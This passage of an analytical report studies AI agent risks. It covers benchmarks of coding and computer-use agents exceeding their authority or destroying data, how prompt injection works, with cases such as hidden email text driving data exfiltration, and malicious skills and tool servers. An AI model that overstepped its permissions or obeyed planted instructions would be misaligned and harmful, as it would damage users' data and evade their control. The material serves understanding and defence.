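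Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with four coding agents and six models. Fixed rules, applied to the agent's commands and to the files before and after, decided whether it had exceeded its authority. On average it did so in 10.8% of runs. The rates for the three models that they tested in all four products were:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
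| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so a model's error rate depends on the product it runs in. Qu and colleagues attribute the low figures for OpenHands to its design, which makes the agent ask before continuing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, also reports that the same models behave very differently in different products.

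The percentages overstate damage in two ways. The rules count unauthorised reading of a private file as a violation, though it may harm nobody. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged violations were also false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the runs with that statement and in 17.1% of the runs without it. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the statement was removed. This suggests that explicit limits help, and that a test stating them will make agents look safer than they are with users who don't. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers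 also varied other features of the scenarios.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher figure, with overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. Its method adapts the scenarios to bring out that behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it occurs on typical requests.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures more aggressively. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, on ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible accident and slightly reworded the request to make that accident more likely, without asking for anything harmful. If the agent completed the reworded task safely, the model revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times. In one case, the user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent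 weakened the machine's security by switching on password login for the whole machine.

There were 361 starting points, each pairing a possible accident with a reworded request. With Claude Haiku 4.5, up to 72.5% of the starting points involving the operating system eventually led to harm, as did up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. For Claude Opus 4.5, on a sample of 120, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%. The Haiku results include only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with their original wording, so the harm occurred purely because somebody had searched for a wording that would cause it.

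A language model also judged the harm in these runs, and it sometimes overreported it. In a set of 30 especially risky starting points involving the operating system, it found harm by Opus 4.5 in 93.3%, but human reviewers confirmed harm in only 56.7%. Even the confirmed rate is high for innocent requests, but it is evidence that such wordings exist, not that users often type them.

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the judge by checking each result with two hidden programs, one for the task and one for a particular harm. They had models make small changes to the instructions of 200 shell-scripting tasks, kept 1,046 versions in which an agent had completed the task correctly while also causing the harm, and selected 150 of these. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and is safe to run twice. It can make the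 script safe to run twice by emptying the file it copied from, which the user never asked it to change.

Chen and colleagues gave the 150 tasks to four stronger models that they had not used to build the benchmark. On average, these models completed 95.1% of the tasks, 37.0% safely and 58.2% while causing the designated harm. The 58.2% is high partly because a weaker agent had already failed every task. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of 25 sampled tasks as invalid, for instance because a user might have expected the supposed harm. Still, the result shows that stronger models make many of the same mistakes as weaker ones.

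Wang and colleagues ran the tests closest to real accidents, rebuilding 96 reported incidents offline as 108 experiments. Nearly all the experiments had a control version without the hazard identified in the report as the cause. In the rebuilt Replit incident, for example, the project's tests used the production database, while in the control they used a temporary one. The researchers used code to check the final state for harm. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. In the 48 experiments with no attacker, they caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs with the hazard.

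Agents caused harm at near-zero rates in the controls and at high rates when the hazard was present. This suggests that the overall frequency of accidents depends on how often an agent meets a hazard (*h*) and how often it causes harm when it does (*r*). The share of tasks that end in harm is roughly *h* × *r*. Laboratory tests measure *r* for the hazards their designers chose, but nobody has measured *h*, so every experiment above is compatible with very different accident rates. For example, if *r* is 25%, one task in 400 ends in harm when one task in a hundred contains a hazard, and one in 40,000 when one task in ten thousand does.

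### Many small chances

Even a very low error rate makes harm likely if an agent acts often enough. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 actions is about 63%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since no study has measured the real figure. With *p* at 0.01%, the chance is about 10% over 1,000 actions and about 63% over 10,000.

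The evidence is against the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that has mistaken the live folder for a copy will probably make several harmful changes in a row. Suppose that harmful errors come in bursts of five, with the average still at 0.1% per action. Bursts then occur once every 5,000 actions on average, and the chance of at least one harmful error in 1,000 actions is about 18%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. The expected number of harmful actions stays the same, so damage occurs less often but is greater when it does.

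Errors can also cluster by user. Suppose one user in ten has a hazard in their setup, such as tests connected to a live database, and the agent errs in 1% of its actions there and never anywhere else. The average error rate is again 0.1%. Over 1,000 actions each, the user with the hazard is almost certain to suffer harm (1 − 0.99^1000 is above 99.99%), while the other nine suffer none. The average doesn't match any user's actual risk, and removing the hazard from the one setup does more good than asking all ten users to be careful.

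Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated 15 of their experiments 30 times each with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. The experiments that caused harm were the same ones that had done so in the earlier runs. The controls produced no harm in 600 runs. Whether an agent causes harm evidently depends heavily on the situation, but chance also plays a part, since agents often got through hazardous situations safely.

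Clustering also limits what a user can learn from a clean record. If actions were independent, a user who saw no harm in about 3,000 of them could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But if errors depend on hazards, a user can infer little from 3,000 harmless actions in one project about the next, which may have a shared database or a folder that links to an unexpected location.

### Whether newer models err less

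Newer models usually do better than their predecessors in tests that compare the two, but not always. On Chen and colleagues' 150 tasks, the rate of completing a task while causing harm fell from 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5, a difference well outside the margin of error. The smaller drop from 53.7% for GPT-5.5-Pro to 50.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on their most dangerous starting points, 30 involving the operating system and 30 involving several applications. The automatic judge recorded harm by Opus 4.5 in 28 of the operating system cases and 27 of the others, compared with 24 and 21 for Opus 4.6. The samples are small, and the judge had already been found to overcount harm by Opus 4.5.

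Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 after their main experiments. It caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 rebuilt incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same incidents. The comparison excludes 30 incidents for which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and Sonnet 5.5 might have done better or worse on those. Older or weaker models also reproduced 23 of the harms that the five models had avoided. This is consistent with newer models being safer, but the researchers ran the older or weaker models only where the five had avoided harm, so the test could not have shown them doing better.

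A more capable model is not necessarily more careful. In tests of agentic coding, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it described the absolute rates as low. Developers also train models specifically to be careful, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid actions that destroy data.

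The next generation reversed that setback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This comparison is the most useful for estimating everyday risk, because the tasks came from actual work rather than a search for failures. But the flagged behaviour did not necessarily cause damage, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

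In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to a real incident of this kind, so it measures improvement on a problem the company already knew about. OpenAI also cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test.

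A lower error rate reduces the risk to a user only if the user doesn't give the agent proportionally more work. If errors are independent, halving the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% per action lowers the chance of harm over 1,000 actions from 63% to 39%, but the chance returns to 63% if the user then lets the agent take 2,000 actions.

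## Prompt injection: content that an agent mistakes for instructions

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text or images in the material it reads as instructions. Unlike the accidents described so far, it involves an attacker, who needs no access to the user's device or account and only has to put a message where the agent will read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for a company's internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

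In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user manipulates the model, usually to get help that its developer has trained it to refuse. Terminology varies somewhat. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection for instructions that arrive in third-party content. Only the indirect kind threatens people who use an agent honestly.

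A person targeted by phishing may notice something odd about the message and ask a colleague, but a person whose agent is targeted by prompt injection may never see the message. The two kinds of attack are becoming more alike, though. In a March 2026 post quoted by The Hacker News, a security news site, OpenAI said that attackers now add elements of social engineering to the text they plant, to persuade the agent as well as instruct it.

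The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside publicly showed that GPT-3 would abandon its task if the text it was processing contained an instruction to do so. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. Kumar and colleagues credit the work on indirect injection with establishing that an attacker can redirect an application through the content it retrieves, without direct access to the model. At that time, the usual result was a strange answer on a screen. Agents can now send mail and run commands, so an injection can also cause them to take harmful actions.

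### Why models confuse content with instructions

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request, the earlier steps of the task and the web page the agent has just opened, and the model's next output depends on all of it. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test*, an August 2026 study by security researchers at the Chinese technology company, traces this process in the source code of DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents. The harness adds any tool output to its next request to the model.

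Harnesses mark where the user's message and a tool's output begin, and developers train models to prioritize the developers' rules over the user's request, and the user's request over a web page. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the model has only learned to give them weight. It may still follow a planted sentence that is persuasive enough, and nothing in its design rules this out.

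Perfect labels showing who wrote each sentence would not settle every case either, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, such as an installation guide or a manager's email. The agent then has to judge which of those instructions fall within the user's request, and it can get this wrong. Creating a folder may be a reasonable step in an installation guide, but uploading the contents of another folder probably is not.

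Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by inserting the visitor's input directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a name can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever is in the slot as a value, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command.

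This protection works because database commands have a strict grammar, so software can determine exactly where the command ends and the value begins. A language model has no equivalent step. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

Even a better-designed model would face another difficulty. A patient's name should never change a database command, but the content an agent reads is supposed to change what it does. If a timetable shows that the nine o'clock train is full, the agent should book the next one. If the timetable went into a slot whose contents could never influence the next action, the agent would be safe but useless for this task. Designers can still borrow part of the database remedy by fixing the possible actions in advance, so that a timetable can affect which train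 the agent books but can't cause it to send an email.

### From planted content to an effect

Tencent Zhuque Lab describes how an attack proceeds using terms from taint analysis, a method of tracing untrusted input through a program. The attacker places content in a web page, document or message. The agent reads it with a tool that Tencent calls a source, and the harness passes it to the model. The model changes its plan and calls a sink, a tool with an effect outside the conversation, such as sending mail or running a command. In one of Tencent's runs, the user asked the agent to summarize quarterly updates on a web page. The page also contained another task, and after reading it the agent carried out file operations in a test directory. The command tool was simulated, so no real server lost data.

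The operating system allows the agent to call the sink because the user gave the agent permission to send mail or run commands. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

Prompt injection can cause harm even when an agent's permissions are less powerful than shell access. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's mail and documents. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that an outsider could use a crafted email to make Copilot send private data out of the company. The user did not have to click on anything in the email. When they asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email while searching for relevant material. Copilot needed access to the mailbox to do its job, but anyone who knows the address can put text in a mailbox.

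Kumar and colleagues classify the attack as a demonstrated capability rather than a realised harm because nobody documented any damage to a customer, although the paper describing it has "real-world exploit" in its title.

In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor found a similar way to extract data from OpenClaw, an agent that users control through chat apps. When someone posts a link, apps such as Telegram and Discord request the linked page to build a preview. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could use planted content to make OpenClaw write a link to the attacker's site with private information in the address. The app's preview request then sent that information to the attacker. Avoiding suspicious links did not protect users, because the data had already been sent by the time they saw the reply.

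Each component did roughly what its designers intended. OpenClaw replied to its user, and the messaging app fetched the link in the reply. But the app's designers had assumed that fetching a link from a chat participant was harmless, which is not true when the participant is an agent that can access the user's private data and may follow instructions from strangers. An agent's developers might not count replying to the user as permission to send data to the outside world, but here a reply could do that.

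In a 2026 test by AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether an untrusted open-source codebase was safe. Instructions planted in the code led the agents to run malicious commands on the user's machine during the check, despite the products' existing safeguards.

AI Now's policy brief shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. The problem is hard to avoid because an agent must read code to review it, and a thorough review often involves building the program and running its tests. A user could prevent this particular outcome by restricting the agent to reading, but the agent would then miss faults that appear only when the program runs. The agent could also be led to report that dangerous code is safe, so AI Now warns against using such reports for security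 decisions.

### How often injections succeed

Tencent tested DeepSeek Harness with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and no added safeguards. The 14,560 runs covered every combination of 35 attacker goals, 16 kinds of content such as web pages and spreadsheets, two ways of supplying the content and 13 ways of presenting the attack. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to fixed rules and in 5.3% according to a language model that read the records.

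These averages combine two kinds of goal with very different results. Three goals only required the agent to include a marker phrase in its output, and it did so in 35.7% of runs. The other 32 required an action, such as sending an email or transferring money, which the agent took in 2.5% of runs. The first three goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but more than half of the successes. The 2.5% is therefore the better measure of what agents do, though it comes from one model in a developer preview without extra protection.

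The success rate also depended on the form of the attack. When the testers supplied content as text, the most effective way of presenting the instruction succeeded in 17.0% of runs, compared with 5.7% for a plainly stated instruction. Attacks using one kind of content never succeeded when the testers supplied it as text, but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when the agent extracted it from a real file. A developer who tests an agent only by pasting text into it would have missed this vulnerability. Instructions hidden in skills succeeded in roughly 15% of runs, about three times the rate for web pages.

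The most comparable figures for the leading American models come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in hijacking agents. It worked with developers and with British and American government institutes to build a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from these contests, choosing ones that worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, calling tools and operating a desktop, and the attackers try to cause serious harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments.

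On this benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison. Attacks on it succeeded 9.2% of the time within fifteen attempts, and the rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI reported that, with safeguards on, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time over fifteen attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both system cards date from September 2026, and both companies released newer versions in November.

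Test conditions differed somewhat between developers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with other filters that can hand a request to an older Claude model. It tested other developers' models in their public versions, which may include extra protection. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the contests, because contestants had tailored attacks to those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means that every remaining model faced attacks designed for a different model.

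Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance, because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts and trains on the same scenarios that the test uses. The safeguards in the table are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and, in the browser test, also a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Testers, rather than Shade, developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

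| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, only 0.3% of coding attacks on the same model succeeded within fifteen attempts. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its individual attempts. A claim that a model resists 99% of injections therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

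Anthropic regards the stronger Shade test as much harsher than reality, with some justification. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup, can't practise on it, and risks detection with each failed attempt. But popular agents share models and harnesses, so an attacker can install the same product and practise on that. A secret company configuration gives some protection, much more than a default installation of a free coding agent.

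In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a filter meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and this filter passed about 64% of the requests to the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter therefore exposed honest users to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

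The zero is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist a determined attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so the result shows that attacks learned on older models did not work on this one. An attacker that trained directly on Fable 5.1 might do better. The filter had also diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have been the more dangerous ones.

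Google has published less that an outsider can use. VentureBeat reports that Google claimed increased resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 model card and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates. A buyer can't tell from a relative improvement whether attacks still succeed 1% or 30% of the time. The 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash is more informative, although it comes from a competitor's report.

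### Injections outside the laboratory

People plant instructions for AI systems in ordinary material. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers, evidently aimed at reviewers who were using a chatbot to read them. The Hacker News lists other uses, including getting past automated advertising checks, influencing hiring decisions, promoting websites in search results and suppressing negative reviews. Most of these attacks target systems that judge or summarise. The attacker wants a more favourable judgement, which the system can give without having permission to do anything else.

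There is much less evidence of agents taking harmful actions because of such text. Prompt injection contributed to few of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and the Copilot and link-preview cases were demonstrations. Successful thefts may be under-reported, because people usually notice when an agent deletes a folder, but may not notice when it forwards an email, since the original stays in the mailbox. Still, if injection were already a common way to steal from people through their agents, there would probably be more named victims by now.

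Some attacks only look like prompt injection. The security company Huntress found criminals distributing fake OpenClaw installers that contained password-stealing software, and one of the malicious pages became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search results. An AI system helped spread the page, but people installed the software themselves, so a count of real-world prompt injections would need to exclude this case. However, an agent that searched for the installer and ran it could have done the same damage without a person's involvement.

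### Whether better training can be enough

Developers report fast progress from training. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on making Gemini 2.5 more resistant, and Google (2025) attributes a significant improvement to training on adversarial examples. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In its internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. Successful attacks therefore became about 18 times rarer in one generation. Half a dozen more improvements of that size would leave very few successful attacks, and optimists argue that prompt injection could become like a rare hardware fault, which engineers tolerate without a complete cure.

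Unlike a hardware fault, an attacker can look for the conditions in which an attack will do the most damage. The attacker can discard the 99.79% of attempts that fail and reuse the one that worked on every user with a similar setup. The average success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the danger once an attacker has found a reliable method. Small chances also add up over repeated attempts, as they do with accidents.

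AI Now takes the strongest position against relying on training, arguing that developers cannot fix the flaw in the model itself because current models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, and against using agents at all for cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It also doubts that human approval helps much when people are busy and tired of being asked.

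Part of that argument goes too far. The test results show that models can distinguish data from instructions most of the time, though there is no guarantee that they always will. That may be good enough for a tool that sorts newsletters, but not for an agent that runs commands on a hospital's servers. For such an agent, AI Now's advice is reasonable even if the next model is ten times better.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a more moderate view in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have for SQL injection, and advised designers to limit what a hijacked system can do. CNCERT's notice on OpenClaw likewise recommended containers and network restrictions rather than a better model. Chinese authorities went further, moving to keep OpenClaw off office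 computers at government agencies and state-run enterprises, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Hacker News.

The developers don't rely on training alone. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google adds filters, removes suspicious links and asks users for confirmation. Anthropic checks both the content entering the model and the actions it outputs, so an attack has to get past both checks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which tasks agents should be given while some attacks still succeed.

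Like the model, filters of this kind can be wrong, because they also estimate whether something looks dangerous. A fixed rule requires no such estimate. DeepSeek Harness, for instance, lets developers add a guard that can only refuse tool calls, and no later component can allow a call it has refused. If the guard blocks all outgoing mail during a task that involves reading web pages, no instruction on those pages can get mail sent through that tool, even if the model tries to follow it.

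Protecting an agent against prompt injection by restricting it makes it less useful. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read what strangers write and then send messages, often with details from the company's records. Letting it reply only to the original sender and use only that customer's records would prevent much of the possible damage. But someone still has to decide which details belong in the reply, and if the agent decides, a stranger's email can influence its choice.

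## Malicious extensions: poisoned plug-ins, skills and tool servers

An extension is any third-party add-on that gives an agent new abilities. An attack through a malicious extension depends less on chance than one through an instruction planted on a web page, because the user installs the extension deliberately and the agent is supposed to follow its instructions.

### What an agent loads, and when

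*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main types of extension. The oldest is the ChatGPT plug-in, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024. A plug-in gave the model a formal list of requests it could send to the plug-in maker's server. The maker's code ran only on that server, users switched plug-ins on for each conversation, and every plug-in went through a review before publication. People still use the word "plug-in" loosely. CNCERT's warning about "poisoned plug-ins", for example, concerned OpenClaw skills.

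A tool server is a program that offers functions to agents through a shared standard, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024. The agent loads a description of each function and its inputs, calls a function when it needs one, and receives the result. The server may run on somebody else's machine or on the user's computer, with the user's access to files. The standard doesn't require anyone to review a server before people install it.

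A skill is a folder of files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. The only required file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in plain language. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. If a request seems to match a description, the agent loads that skill's full instructions, and it opens other files only when the instructions refer to them. It can also run scripts from the folder, but the model normally receives only their output, not their code.

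An agent loads skill descriptions when it starts, so a harmful sentence in one reaches the model even if the user never uses the skill. A reviewer who skims the description to concentrate on the instructions may miss the text that always reaches the model. A skill's script can also copy a folder to a stranger's server while returning a good summary of a PDF, and the model receives only the summary.

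### Harmful code and harmful sentences

A skill, unlike an ordinary program, can be malicious without containing malicious code. Its instructions might tell the agent to use tools it already has to read the user's login keys and include them in a message. An antivirus program that looks for known malware would not detect this. A skill can also combine code and instructions, with a script that steals the data and a sentence that tells the agent not to mention it.

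The extension usually inherits the agent's permissions as well. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, writes that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so an installed skill has complete control over the agent's identity. What the skill can access depends on the product. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation. A skill's author can list the tools it should use, but the standard doesn't require products to enforce the list. Claude Code applies the list, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

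*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes both skills and packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, as running with full access. The security company Snyk therefore overstates the difference between skills and traditional software packages when it describes the packages as running in isolation. Programmers have been installing strangers' code with their own privileges for years. An agent, however, decides for itself when to use an add-on, and it may act on any sentence the add-on contains.

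So far, attackers have used skills to manipulate the model less than one might expect. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills. Of these features, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in code files, but many were ordinary commands or downloads written into a document. Attacks on the model's instructions or judgement, together with instructions to leak data, made up 33.1%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that most of 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories were conventional malware adapted for delivery through skills.

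### From publication to use

A marketplace that doesn't check extensions relies on their authors' honesty. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old. Two other large catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, list skills from public code repositories without vetting them. This makes it easy to publish in bulk. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed to a single actor, who used templates to imitate known brands.

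People choose extensions by name, ranking and download count. Attackers register misspelled versions of popular names, and Li and colleagues cite reports of automated accounts that downloaded malicious skills in bulk and gave them good reviews. One such skill reached the top of its category. The agent also chooses among installed skills by comparing the user's request with each description, so an author can word a description to get the skill chosen.

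When users install a skill, they approve it based on its description but give it much wider access than the description suggests. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill that was supposed to make GIFs. Once approved, it downloaded and ran real ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. A user who wanted a GIF would have had little reason to expect that approving the skill also allowed it to download a program.

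When an agent uses a skill, it trusts the skill's instructions and the output of its scripts. Among the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, one called "math-calculator" gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and one called "email" secretly copied every message to an outsider. Some agents also read files of standing instructions every time they start, and a skill can write to those files. The agent may then keep following the skill's instructions even after the user deletes the skill.

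### ClawHub in early 2026

The first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, counted 28 such skills by 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Most were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools.

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace, and checked its findings himself. Koi judged 341 of the skills malicious (about 12%) and traced 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 skills with names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line program.

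In the main campaign, a skill's professional-looking documentation falsely told users that they first had to install a helper program. On Windows, this was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, personal files, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

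Users often installed this malware by hand, and Antiy CERT stresses that the attack did not depend on OpenClaw downloading anything. A cautious user could have refused, although an agent with shell access might have installed the malware itself. A few skills did harm without a separate installation. Two contained working market-search code with a hidden backdoor that opened during an ordinary search, and a supposed weather tool sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services.

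Other investigators reached very different totals:

- Antiy CERT found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository as of 5 February, including many that the marketplace had already removed. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them.
- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.
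- By 16 February, Koi's own count had risen to 824, while the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

These totals are compatible, since they cover different dates and use different standards of proof. None of them gives the number of victims. When Antiy CERT published its report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with a combined 14,285 downloads. But a download doesn't show that anybody ran the malware, and attackers can inflate the counter.

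ClawHub's maintainers removed the reported skills and had issued a security advisory by 3 February. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a reporting button, and ClawHub would hide any skill that at least three users reported. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient. Users can report a skill only after noticing a problem, and three accounts could also hide an honest competitor's skill. Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill when it was published.

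### Trusted extensions that turned malicious

Checking an extension before installation can't catch changes its author makes afterwards. Postmark is a service for sending email, and postmark-mcp was a tool server that let agents use it. An outside developer had copied code from Postmark's own project and published the package on npm under the same name. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly and developers recommended the tool to colleagues. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025, and entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) in the public database OSV confirms that it was the first malicious one.

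An agent using the tool would have seen no sign of the theft, because each email reached its intended recipient and the server reported success. A permission that covered only sending email would still have allowed the theft unless it also limited the recipients.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, by about 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the downloads were measured, so the estimate is little more than a guess. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working.

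In a larger campaign in July 2026, attackers published copies of real skills under similar names on skills.sh, a catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that these copies also stayed harmless at first, while their install counts grew. The attackers then added instructions that told agents to collect login keys and cloud credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* found that the skills were trending on 11 July and still trending on 1 August, when the researchers noticed them.

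The displayed installs exceeded 1.7 million, but this figure counts downloads rather than victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users still have to delete installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Li and colleagues report that removal took less than twelve hours after notification, but copies survived in other repositories and on sites that had mirrored the catalogue.

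Both campaigns exploited how approval usually applies to an extension's name and carries over when its contents change. Users can protect themselves by staying on a version they have checked, but they then miss security fixes. The protection also fails if the extension fetches its instructions from a website each time it runs.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, even if its author is honest. For example, it might install the newest version of a library without checking what that version contains. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. Headlines often conflate the two. In February 2026, a Snyk headline about ClawHub reported 1,467 "malicious payloads", whereas *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* confirmed 76 cases by hand.

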